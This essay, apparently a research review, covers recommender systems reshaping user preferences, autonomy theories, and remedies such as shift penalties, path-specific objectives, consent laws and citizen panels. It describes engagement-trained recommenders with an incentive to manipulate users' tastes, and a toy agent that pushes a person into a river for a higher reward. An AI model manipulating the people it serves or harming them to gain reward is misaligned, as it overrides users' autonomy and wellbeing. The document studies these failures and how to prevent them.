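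People also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from learning or experience they have sought out, and object when someone else deliberately changes their preferences without permission. Ashton and Franklin count this as manipulation even if the person knows it is happening. On this view, a platform doesn't gain permission to shape its users' preferences by publishing its ranking code.

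A recommender could learn meta-preferences by showing users what it has inferred about them. If someone's viewing suggests that they like musicals from the 1970s, the system can show them the films behind that inference, with a prompt to confirm or reject it. If the user rejects it, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. The user who came for cooking lessons might well have rejected a similar inference about quarrels in the first month.

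### Consent before a change

Ashton and Franklin also suggest that the recommender ask users before changing their preferences. If it could predict how a recommendation would affect a user's preferences, it could describe the effect and let the user decline. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's contents before they watch it, though not about how it will affect them.

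The proposal depends on a prediction that no platform can yet make for an individual. The experiments described earlier estimate average effects on groups, and suggest that asking for consent to single items would achieve little, since a whole session of slanted videos on the copy of YouTube barely changed most people's opinions. An accurate notice about one clip would have to say that it has almost no effect, even if a thousand such clips together had a large one. It would make more sense to ask for consent to a whole feed, with a notice such as "After two months on this feed, people tend to want more political argument", which a platform could base on a randomised experiment.

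Another difficulty is that a user can approve a series of small changes that add up to one they would have refused at the start. Suppose a user wants quarrels to make up 0.1 of the feed and would accept any change of up to 0.05 from whatever they currently want. Each time they agree, they get used to the new level and would accept another step, so six approvals take them to 0.4. The recommender could avoid this by asking about the total change from the original 0.1, but that would give special weight to the user's earlier self and risk lock-in.

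Asking for consent also works poorly when a recommendation introduces someone to a new interest. Before watching the video on garden design, the future gardener neither wanted to become interested in gardens nor objected to it. If asked for permission, the gardener would probably have been indifferent, and if the recommender had treated that as a refusal, the gardener would have lost something of lasting value.

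### When the endorsement shifts too

Ashton and Franklin raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that a recommender could aim to change users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with the users' full approval. They don't know how easy this would be and leave it as a question for research.

In their table's terms, a guilty pleasure can end with the user losing either the taste or the guilt. A viewer who feels guilty about watching quarrels may set a time limit or reject the next clip, but will do neither once the guilt is gone. A recommender trained for long-run engagement therefore does better if the user loses the guilt. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present, but nobody has shown that any deployed system pursues it.

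How much protection meta-preferences give depends on how stable they are. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but won't change their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, argues the opposite with the adoption example. Someone who prefers to stay childless also wants to have that preference, and if they adopt, both will probably change together.

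The examples involve two kinds of change, a passing appetite and a new way of life. The effect of years of daily recommendations falls somewhere between them. The popularity of screen-time limits is some evidence of stability, but there is no comparable evidence on how people feel about their taste in content.

Pettigrew also asks when a person must endorse a preference for it to count as their own. If it's enough to endorse the preference while having it, then an addict's preference for the drug counts once the addict has come to approve of the addiction. If the person must have endorsed it beforehand, then the new preferences of most people changed by parenthood or a serious illness don't count. The quarrel viewer's preference counts under the first version but not the second, so we can't apply the endorsement standard to it without first deciding when the endorsement must happen.

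Relying on the user's endorsement also leads to a regress. If oppression or manipulation can distort a first-order desire, it can also distort the judgement that approves of it, and a third-order judgement would need checking in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual response, which is to add conditions on how the person came to reflect as they do. Those conditions make the preference's history relevant.

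### Whether the person would have resisted

The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. The lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
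3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The first condition concerns resistance while the desire was developing. Suppose that in the second month someone had told the quarrel viewer that the service was replacing cooking lessons with quarrels because quarrels kept them watching. They might have been annoyed and rejected the next few clips. If they were told today, they might laugh and keep watching. Under Christman's wording, the reaction in the second month is the relevant one. A looser version would consider only whether the person would reject the desire on learning its origins now, but the shaped preference could influence that reaction.

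A platform could approximate this test by showing a random half of its new users a monthly account of how their recommendations had changed and why, then comparing how often the two groups rejected items or altered their settings. If the informed users resisted much more, many of the others had probably acquired preferences that fail the first condition. The experiment would miss people who are too tired or distracted to think about the account, but the second condition covers such cases.

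Alfred Mele's later book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives a reason to consider the history of a person's preferences. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth values many other things more, so their dean hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in her overnight without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her values just as firmly. A test based only on their present states of mind cannot distinguish the two, even though Beth's devotion to philosophy does not seem to be her own, because the dean had it implanted.

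Beth's case shows that present endorsement isn't always enough. Unlike the brainwashers, though, a feed works over months, and the user can skip videos, talk to friends or close the app in the meantime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele holds that autonomous people must be able to reflect critically on their desires and alter them in light of that reflection. The quarrel viewer had hundreds of chances to do this, though perhaps little reason to, while Beth had none during the brainwashing.

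The philosopher Ben Colburn has argued that preferences formed through covert influences are defective. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with such preferences. Much of a feed's influence also isn't covert in this sense. For example, the gardener can know that an algorithm introduced them to garden design and enjoy it just as much.

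### Sour grapes

In the fable that gave Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster, a social theorist, called the result an adaptive preference. He reserved the term for changes that happen unconsciously, and called deliberate efforts to want what one can have "character planning".

Feeds also narrow people's options, but Enoch (2020) shows in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that fewer preferences are adaptive than people tend to think. A teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, learns that she lacks the talent for music. If she chooses philosophy over law, her ranking hasn't changed. Her preference is adaptive only if she now prefers philosophy to music and would choose it even if she could become a great composer. Giving up on something after learning that it requires more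 sacrifice than expected isn't adaptive either.

By this measure, a user who watches quarrels because the cooking lessons have disappeared from the feed is only settling for what remains. The calmer feed helps to check this, because it brings the cooking lessons back and the user still turns it down. But if the calmer feed lacks direct messages, as the chronological feed on Meta's apps did, the user may be turning it down to keep those messages.

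Even if the viewer really does prefer quarrels to cooking lessons, the preference may not be adaptive. It would be adaptive if they had talked themselves out of cooking when the lessons became hard to find, as the fox did with the grapes. But months of watching quarrels may instead have changed their taste in the ordinary way, just as Enoch used to love quinoa salad and now finds it dull. The simulations of preference shift described earlier mostly assume something like this second process, in which exposure or clicking strengthens an interest, so adaptive preferences are only a partial guide to what recommenders do.

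An adaptive preference isn't always a bad one to have. Donald Bruckner defended such preferences in 2009, and according to Enoch, Bruckner sees no reason for people to give them less weight when deciding what to do. Enoch agrees that adapting is often sensible, since someone who keeps chasing what they can't have may be miserable, but finds a flaw in how these preferences form. The teenager prefers philosophy because wanting music would make her unhappy, and that has no bearing on which career is better. Her preference is like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. This flaw makes the preference irrational in one respect but, in Enoch's view, no less her own.

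### Tests that look at what the person wants

The hardest cases come from work on poverty and oppression. Enoch describes a young woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this fully and feel no conflict, in which case her preference would meet Frankfurt's standard. It might also meet Christman's, because a person oppressed thoroughly enough may never think of resisting.

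Some philosophers respond by judging what such people want. Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that every person should have, such as bodily health, and gives little weight to a preference for falling below the minimum. Serene Khader considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up under better conditions.

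These tests are easy to pass, and few tastes in online content would fail them, though those of someone who loses sleep and friends to a feed might come close. Khader's last condition suggests that a longer trial of the calmer feed would test the quarrel viewer's preference better than the single evening they gave it. After a month they might want quarrels less, much as people who gave up Facebook for a month used it less afterwards.

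Enoch rejects tests based on content alone. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would pass such a test, though it would hardly be the person's own. And almost any preference could be autonomous against some background. For example, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, in a society that did not expect it of her.

### Preferences shaped by a wrong

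Enoch's own proposal is historical and moral. A preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The hungry woman's preference fails this test because a social order that wrongs her produced it, while the fox's preference passes because nobody wronged the fox. If Aesop had stolen the fox's grapes and the fox had stopped wanting them for that reason, the fox's preference would fail too.

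The phrase "in the appropriate way" matters because a wrong can be part of a preference's history without making the preference any less the person's own. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano. If he comes to love playing it and still does after his release, that love is his own. He admits he has no precise rule for separating such cases from those in which the wrong does undermine the preference.

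To apply to recommenders, the proposal needs a wrong other than the shaping itself. Enoch points out that it would be circular to say both that a feed wrongs people by taking away their autonomy and that their preferences lack autonomy because the feed wrongs them. Deceiving people or exploiting their distress would be an independent wrong. Brown mentions a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel stressed or worthless, which could have let advertisers target them at those moments.

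The automatic resets on Facebook and Instagram are another candidate, because the District Court of Amsterdam found that they unlawfully undermined users' choice of feed. Someone might repeatedly choose the chronological feed, be returned to the profiled one each time, and acquire a taste for quarrels there. The wrong seems closely connected to that taste, because the resets kept the user on a feed that promotes whatever engages people, including quarrels. If the same person had acquired a taste for garden design there, the case would look more like the piano. But the resets would have exposed the user to both kinds of video in the same way, so distinguishing the two cases depends heavily on Enoch's phrase, which is left unexplained.

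Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous if the wrong that helped form it was more serious or played a larger part. People can make a suspect preference their own, perhaps by recognising how it arose and endorsing it anyway, provided their motives for endorsing it don't come from the same wrong. A platform could make this easier by telling users how their feeds have changed.

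### The quarrel viewer and the gardener

The standards lead to different verdicts on the two users. The table covers the case where the quarrel viewer would have disliked the change at the start but now approves of it, and the gardener had no view about gardening beforehand.

| Standard | Quarrel viewer | Gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the preference now | Passes | Passes |
| Endorsed it, or the change, beforehand | Fails | No view either way |
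| Would not have resisted the process (Christman) | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Is not a case of sour grapes (Elster) | Unclear | Passes |
| Is compatible with a minimally good life (Nussbaum) | Passes unless the cost is severe | Passes |
| No wrong shaped it (Enoch) | Depends on what the platform did | Depends on what the platform did |

A survey today would miss the difference, because both users would say they like what they watch and are glad to like it. They differ most clearly in the rows about what each would have said before or during the change. A platform that wanted this information would have to collect it early, by asking new users what they hope to get from the service and which habits they want to avoid.

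The ranking rule may also have been the same for both users. Christman's test separates them only because they would have reacted differently to learning about it. The verdicts also depend on the details. If the first viewer had once hoped to get involved in local politics, and the quarrels had led them to do so, they might pass the test in every row. A gardener who had hoped to spend less time online, but instead watched gardening videos until three every morning, might fail several.

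Brown's account of authenticity helps explain why the gardener's case seems benign. For Brown, being authentic requires understanding oneself as well as acting on desires one endorses, and people often learn about themselves from what others recommend. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after recommendations prompted her to think about her sexuality, which only she could judge. Netflix had kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify had suggested a playlist it called "sapphic".

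Someone can also draw the wrong lesson from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives. But the recommender may have chosen the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. To avoid such mistakes, users would need to know which similarities to other people the system is using, and Brown concedes that engineers can't yet explain the most complex recommenders well. Christman's test has the same weakness in practice, since a user's reaction to a false account of how their taste developed is little evidence of whether they would have resisted the real process.

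Brown also sees a tension between self-discovery and control. If House had limited Spotify to playing only what she asked for, she might never have seen the playlist. Brown proposes that the system tell the user what pattern it has found and ask whether they want more of that content. This would have worked for the gardener, and it could have given the quarrel viewer a chance to refuse if the question had come early enough.

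### The charge of paternalism

All these standards allow someone to say that a user's sincere wish isn't fully the user's own, which critics find paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, and the lack of it, as in young children, as an invitation for others to intervene. Telling the quarrel viewer that their taste lacks autonomy therefore sounds like a first step towards overriding it. A platform could also abuse the idea by deciding that users who reject its most engaging posts picked up that attitude from newspaper articles about social media, and use this as a reason to ignore their objections.

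Enoch's main reply is that judging a preference doesn't settle what anyone may do about it. Enoch separates two values that people call autonomy. Nonalienation means a person's life follows their own deep commitments, and sovereignty means they have the last word. A preference shaped by injustice lacks nonalienation, but the person who holds it is still sovereign, and refusing to accept their choice can violate that sovereignty. On this view, the quarrel viewer's setting should normally stand even if their taste fails every historical test.

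Enoch answers the complaint that the judgement is insulting by saying that the fault lies in the situation and in whoever created it. The judgement also leaves open whether the person is responsible for their actions. Enoch warns would-be rescuers that if someone has chosen the best of several bad options, removing that option without improving the others makes things worse. A lonely person whose main company is a comment section full of arguments could be in that position.

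An override is a command as well as evidence, so a platform can follow it without treating it as proof of what is good for the user. The service could leave the quarrel viewer's feed as it is, but not count their satisfaction as a sign that the ranking works well, and keep their clicks out of the data used to decide what newcomers see. Nobody would lose a choice, and the service would be less likely to steer the next person who comes for cooking lessons towards quarrels.

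Another mild response is extra scrutiny, such as asking someone to confirm a decision, which is much less intrusive than refusing it. In medical ethics, *First among equals* (Pennings and Symons) considers whether preferences that rest on social injustice, and may perpetuate it, should carry the same authority as autonomous ones. A service could ask the quarrel viewer once whether they would like to try the calmer feed for a month, and accept the answer.

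Defenders of the endorsement standard can also say that it relies on the user's own judgement. When someone sets a time limit and the app enforces it at midnight, the app is following their instructions. Pettigrew shows why this doesn't fully answer the charge. Many philosophers think that removing an option a person would have chosen reduces their autonomy. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, the limit may be part of how they run their life, but if it belongs to the self at each time, the self at midnight has lost an option because of an earlier self's decision.

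The charge still largely holds where a platform goes further and overrules a stated wish. Writing about oppression, Enoch says that it is very hard to know which description fits a given person, and that the inquiry needed to find out may itself be morally unacceptable. For a recommender, that inquiry would mean recording how each user's tastes, moods and regrets developed over several years, which is more intimate than anything the quarrel viewer agreed to when they signed up for cooking lessons. The section "Ways to keep an override independent of the recommender" discusses whether anyone else could decide in the user's place.

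## Ways to keep an override independent of the recommender

A platform that did less to change what people want would have less need to judge which of their wishes are their own. Training the recommender differently is one way to do this. Other remedies change when and how users override the recommender, or let someone else, such as a parent or a legislature, make the decision.

### Penalising shifts in preference

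Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that, before releasing a new recommender, platforms estimate how it would change users' preferences. They also proposed training recommenders to avoid changes that nobody has reason to trust.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, but a platform knows which lists of items it showed people and which items they picked. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these histories to guess a user's next preferences. An assumed rule then converts the guess into a chance of picking each item on the next list, in proportion to

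(item's share of the list) × e^(β × fit with the user's preferences)

where a high β means that the user nearly always picks what fits best. Training adjusts the network until its predicted picks match the real ones.

The trained network can simulate users of a recommender that doesn't exist yet. The new recommender offers a list, the network simulates a user's pick, and the pick is added to the history the network uses to estimate that user's next preferences. Repeating this for many simulated users shows how the recommender would change their preferences.

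Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" and penalise the recommender for departing from them, rather than trying to define good changes. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is whatever shift would occur if the user saw random items. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could access and take in all content, but they settle for a random feed because at least no recommender is choosing what the user sees.

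The penalised recommender therefore maximises an equally weighted sum of three scores. The scores measure how well the picked items fit the user's present preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed on a random feed. These correspond to three of the rules compared earlier: the present self, the initial self and the self without the system.

| Preferences used to score the feed | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Reinforcement learning, with penalty |
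|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total (from unrounded scores) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produces the most satisfied users, but the same feed scores slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the feed suits their initial preferences even better than their present ones. The penalty reduces engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. But that drop puts the score below that of the ordinary myopic recommender, and it is large compared with the gains of a fraction of a percent that companies in this business report.

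### What the simulated users were like

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences a recommender would have an incentive to change. They represented preferences as angles on a circle, with every user starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 degrees or, especially, 270 degrees. Consistent users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender does better if it moves users' preferences towards those angles.

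The users also expected future lists to resemble recent ones, and shifted towards preferences that such lists would satisfy, giving up some of what they currently liked. This is closer to the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour than to the simulations in which exposure alone strengthens an interest. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate users would lead to actual manipulation, and that not every real setting will be like this. The results therefore show that the penalty can work when there is manipulation to prevent, but not how common such manipulation is.

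The scores in the table also come from recommenders trained with full access to the simulated users, whereas a platform would have to rely on the learned network. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders using the network, the penalty still worked, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. But the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total as 7.17. For the unpenalised recommender in the table, it estimated the random-feed score as 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The network correctly ranked penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones, but a platform that only checked for negative scores would have missed the problem.

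Both baselines would be flawed on a real service. For long-standing users, the initial preferences would be those they had when the measurements began, which brings back the problem of lock-in. The recommender also influences a random feed, because people wrote the posts in it for an audience the recommender would find. The penalty would also discourage the recommender from showing garden design to the user who came for recipes, unless random videos would have given them the same interest. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

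### Rewarding the clicks of the original user

A penalty gives the recommender an incentive to keep the user's preferences near a baseline. Another approach tries to remove any incentive either to change them or to keep them fixed.

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse recommenders with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. The recommender's choice of posts affects the user's opinions, both affect clicks, and clicks are the reward. They prove that the recommender can have an incentive to control the user's opinions exactly when the diagram contains a path from the choice of posts through those opinions to the reward.

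Their remedy removes the last step of the path, where the user's changed preferences affect the recommender's reward. The designer trains a separate model to predict what the user would click on without any influence from the feed, and rewards the recommender for those predicted clicks. Suppose the user who came for cooking lessons would at first click on 50% of cooking videos and 20% of quarrels, but a month of quarrels would raise the second figure to 60%. If the reward comes from real clicks, the recommender benefits from showing a month of quarrels. If it comes from the model, the reward for a quarrel stays at 0.2 even after the user's tastes change, so cooking remains the better choice. The model's predictions reflect counterfactual preferences, which the user may no longer have.

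This approach works only if the model describes the original user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post by itself. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that platforms commonly learn to predict clicks from past user data, which already reflect how people respond to recommendations. If the data in the example came from people who had watched quarrels for a month, the model would estimate the "original" click rate at 60%. The recommender would then show quarrels from the first day and would appear to have no incentive to change anyone.

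### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's preferences are an example, since few designers would want to specify which preferences people ought to have.

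1. The designer marks the user's preferences as delicate.
2. The designer chooses a default way of recommending, such as at random.
3. A simulation predicts how the user's preferences would develop under the default.
4. The simulation scores each possible recommendation as if the user had those preferences, whatever the recommendation would really do to them.
5. Training maximises this score.

If simulating the default is too hard, the designer can use a simple rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them fixed at their current values.

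In a small example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get the 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the objective scores every plan as if the person stayed where they were, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

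Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. A recommender with it would follow the user's present self without trying to change it. It would not convert Bob to conspiracy theories to get clicks later, but it would show him conspiracy videos if a friend had converted him, or if it had done so itself by accident. When the robot made a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then deliberately used the short path.

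They also reused the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had made readers' interests shift faster. They changed only the score used for selection, so that it measured accuracy as if readers' interests had developed under one of the three defaults. All three versions slowed the shift without noticeably reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, also slowed the shift at first but eventually produced a larger shift than using no remedy.

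### Influence without an incentive

Readers' interests still shifted in all these runs. They shifted somewhat even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. Removing an incentive can't stop this effect, because it occurs without one.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many sides. But they add that stability could fail if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook would also radicalise them. A recommender that only matched current interests would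 then radicalise people without gaining anything from it.

Pursuing a permitted goal can also have the same effect as pursuing a forbidden one. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing the incentive to control one variable does little good if another variable acts as its proxy. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues allowed the recommender to build readers' loyalty, reasoning that good service should earn it. If the articles that build loyalty also narrow readers' interests, the recommender will narrow those interests in pursuit of loyalty.

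Ordinary experiments can't measure the new score beyond a single step, because a platform would need to observe someone who saw one feed while their preferences developed as if they had seen another. So the method, like the penalty, needs a simulator that predicts how people change.

Platforms could still test the results by randomly assigning new users to an ordinary or a modified recommender and comparing the settings they chose six months later. If the modified recommender worked, its users' settings would stay closer than the other group's to what similar people choose without either feed. It would be weaker evidence if their settings matched what they had wanted at the start, because a recommender could also produce that match by keeping people from discovering anything new.

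### Choices made in advance

Changes to training protect the preferences a user has when the training starts, whereas an override can be changed to draw on preferences from other times. The simplest such change is to ask people what they want before the recommender has had much chance to influence them, and to keep to their answers.

In the earlier illustration, the user who joined for cooking lessons would ask at sign-up for quarrels to fill 0.1 of the feed, but might ask for 0.4 two years later. A choice made in advance keeps the share at 0.1. This serves the initial self and satisfies those who think a preference counts only if the person endorsed it beforehand. The best evidence for such choices is the popularity of screen-time limits, although those restrict how much people use a service, not what it shows them.

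Advance choices risk lock-in, and they can't cover interests that a person hasn't discovered yet. The gardener could not have reserved space for garden design. A limit on how fast the feed changes would avoid both problems better than a limit on any topic. For example, a user could ask for a warning whenever a topic's share of the feed reached double its share at sign-up. The gardener would see the warning and carry on, while the quarrel viewer could object in the second month, when they might still want to.

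A service could also wait a week before applying any request to loosen a limit. This would stop someone from lifting a block on betting videos late at night and regretting it in the morning. It would do little about a lasting shift in preferences, because a user who sincerely wants 0.4 today will still want it next week.

### Choices made after a break

People who have used a feed for years can't go back to sign-up, but they can stop using it for a while before they choose. If the feed's influence on their preferences fades during the break, their choice should be closer to the one they would have made without that influence. Taking a break also fits the idea that we should trust a preference more if it persists when conditions improve.

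Even a small change during the break could matter. In the illustration, a user whose ideal had moved three quarters of the way towards the engagement target (s = 0.75) felt a gap of only 0.15 between the feed and their ideal, so they didn't override. Suppose a month away reduces s to 0.6. The user's ideal falls from 0.55 to 0.46. When they return to a feed at 0.70, they feel a gap of 0.24, so they use the control to set the feed to 0.46. That removes 64% of the squared loss, although their preference has moved back by only a fifth of the original shift.

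It is unclear whether tastes fade like this. The month without Facebook reduced later use, but the experiment didn't measure whether people wanted different posts afterward. Switching off X's algorithm left political opinions roughly unchanged, but those users kept following the same accounts, so they weren't cut off from everything the algorithm had introduced.

### Resets that clear follows and history

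A full reset would also remove that material, so it suits users whose own wishes haven't changed but whose stored data still reflect the recommender's earlier influence. On X, clearing recent follows should remove most of the slant the algorithm left in people's chronological feeds, unless they seek out the same accounts again.

However, a reset doesn't change the user's preferences. Given how quickly TikTok's feed adapted in the audit, someone who still had a taste for quarrels could rebuild the old feed in an evening. A reset would therefore be most useful at the end of a break, with the user setting any limits before the recommender starts learning again. A break and a reset together would come closer to the standard of the self without the system than either would alone.

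Few people would want to lose every account they follow, including those of friends. A platform could record which follows began with a recommendation and offer to remove only those, or show users the list and let them decide. Showing the list is gentler, but users would be judging those follows with preferences the recommender has shaped. A better test would be to remove the accounts for a month and then ask users which ones they missed.

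### Users who hold back

Users can also resist influence without any special control, by ignoring some of what the recommender offers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who do this to protect their own views. Opinions lie between −1 and 1. When a user clicks on a recommendation,

new opinion = α × innate opinion + β × average opinion of friends + (1 − α − β) × position of the content

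When the user doesn't click, the last term disappears and the other two weights increase proportionally to make up for its weight. A passive user clicks with the same probability throughout. A reactive user checks after each step whether their opinion has moved more than a set distance from where it started. If it has, they divide their chance of clicking by a fixed number.

Suppose everyone starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at +1, and the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Passive users who click on everything end up at about 0.11. A single reactive user with no friends would return to −1. If that user's friends are all passive, the user settles at

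0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.11 = −0.78

so holding back prevents about four fifths of the shift, and the rest arrives through friends. When Mollabagher and Naghizadeh simulated 10,000 connected users, opinions under the reactive strategy likewise stayed close to those of people who never clicked but did not return to their starting points.

The reactive user protects their opinion by giving up nearly everything the platform offers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero if clicking on everything would push the user past the limit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the user values content compared with keeping their opinion. In the example, if each click is worth the same and λ is the weight on content, the passive strategy is better in the long run for any λ above about 0.47.

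The strategy serves only the initial self, so a user following it treats a change of mind after a good argument like any other drift. It also assumes that users know exactly what they originally thought and how far they have moved. People whose preferences have been shaped often don't know this, and may remember having always enjoyed quarrels. A dated record of their earlier answers would help. The model also assumes that a recommendation has no effect unless the user clicks on it, which is doubtful for headlines and autoplaying videos. The strategy has been explored only in theory and simulation, but the interviews described earlier found that people do adjust what they watch to influence their feeds.

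### Parental consent

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent for certain personalised feeds for minors. New York published its final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. From then on, platforms must switch such feeds off for users under 18 until a parent allows them, according to WKBW's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act sets new social media rules*.

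According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), the law defines "addictive feeds" as feeds of user-generated posts that a platform selects or orders using lasting information about the user or device, or the user's past interactions. A platform falls under the law if its monthly users spend at least 20% of their time there on such feeds, measured over any six months. Search results don't count, nor do recommendations that answer an "express and unambiguous" request. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* adds that chronological feeds and posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow are generally exempt.

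Under these exemptions, a teenager can still tell the platform what they want, but the platform can't infer it from what they watch. The exemption for follows has the weakness seen on X. A sixteen-year-old who has used a personalised feed for three years will keep getting posts from the accounts it led them to follow. The law could do more for children who have not yet joined. If they first use a personalised feed at 18, they will have years of other experience to compare it with, so their overrides as adults should be more independent.

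A parent's decision isn't based on the child's preferences at any age. Its main advantage is that parents have evidence that isn't in the engagement log, such as lost sleep or an abandoned hobby. But a parent who agrees to the feed when the child is thirteen can't know what it will contain when the child is sixteen, and may never look at it.

The rules may not survive in their present form, because NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued in federal court on 23 November 2026 to block them. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults will have to give up privacy to keep their personalised feeds. In NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, its vice president Amy Bos objects that the state "doesn't need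 to replace parents". Her objection fits the law poorly, because parents can switch the feeds back on. The privacy objection is stronger, because adults must pass an age check to get a feed they may have used for years. The rules require at least one age check that doesn't involve a government ID, and they restrict how companies may use the information.

If the rules take effect, researchers could ask seventeen-year-olds in New York and neighbouring states what they want from their feeds, and ask again after they turn 18. Comparing the answers would show whether delayed exposure leads to different requests, although it would not account for teenagers who get round the age check.

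### Legal defaults

New York's law keeps a child's personalized feed off unless a parent consents to it. Lawmakers could set a similar default for adults without banning personalized feeds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but doesn't require them to make it the default.

The inconvenience of changing a setting favours the default. In the illustration, the default was the engagement target of 0.7, and users with s at 0.75 or above stayed there. If the default were 0.1, raising it would be worth the trouble only for users who wanted at least 0.25, which means those with s at 0.25 or above. They would choose their current ideal and less affected users would stay at 0.1, so nobody would keep a setting of 0.7 just to avoid the inconvenience of changing it.

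Such a default would give new users an experience closer to what they would want without the system, while still letting them decide based on what they want now. But no regulator knows each person's 0.1, so a real default would have to be the same for large groups, such as a chronological feed for everyone. The Twitter audit suggests that some people would find this worse than their current feed.

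### Decisions by a panel of citizens

Individual overrides also don't change the ranking weights. A user can reject a post that ranked highly because people replied to it, but can't decide how much a reply should count for everyone. A panel of citizens, chosen by lot and paid for their time, could hear from engineers and critics, compare sample feeds, and recommend weights or defaults to a regulator or the platform.

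A panel has time to reflect, which someone scrolling at midnight lacks, and it can consider effects on other people, such as whether rewarding replies encourages angry posts. But it would give one answer for people with different tastes, so it is better suited to setting the starting point than to removing individual control. Unlike an ordinary override, its decision would also not come from the user. The quarrel viewer could reasonably object to strangers deciding what they enjoy, but would have less reason to object to strangers deciding what a new user sees first.

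### When the deciders use the same feeds

Parents, voters and officials use recommenders too. If feeds have moved everyone's tastes in the same direction, a parent who enjoys quarrels may see no harm in a child watching them. Averaging the judgments of a panel would not correct this, because a hundred people whose tastes had all moved from 0.1 to 0.4 would agree on 0.4.

People whose tastes have been shaped by a feed don't necessarily recommend those tastes to others, however. Many adults limit their own scrolling, and a parent can enjoy something and still not want it to fill a child's evenings. The parent's decision can help as long as the feed influences the parent's judgement less than the child's. If the feed has moved the child's ideal to 0.55 but the parent's view of what suits the child only to 0.25, the parent's choice is much closer to 0.1, though still not independent of the feed.

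A panel can also use differences in how much its members use a feed to estimate what they would want without it. Suppose members who had used a service for four years wanted a share of 0.40 for quarrels, and similar members who had used it for two years wanted 0.25. If the shift grew steadily, the figure for people who had never used it would be 0.10. This estimate could be wrong, because those who stayed longer may have liked quarrels more to begin with. Organisers could get better evidence by randomly assigning some members to a month without the feed before the panel met.

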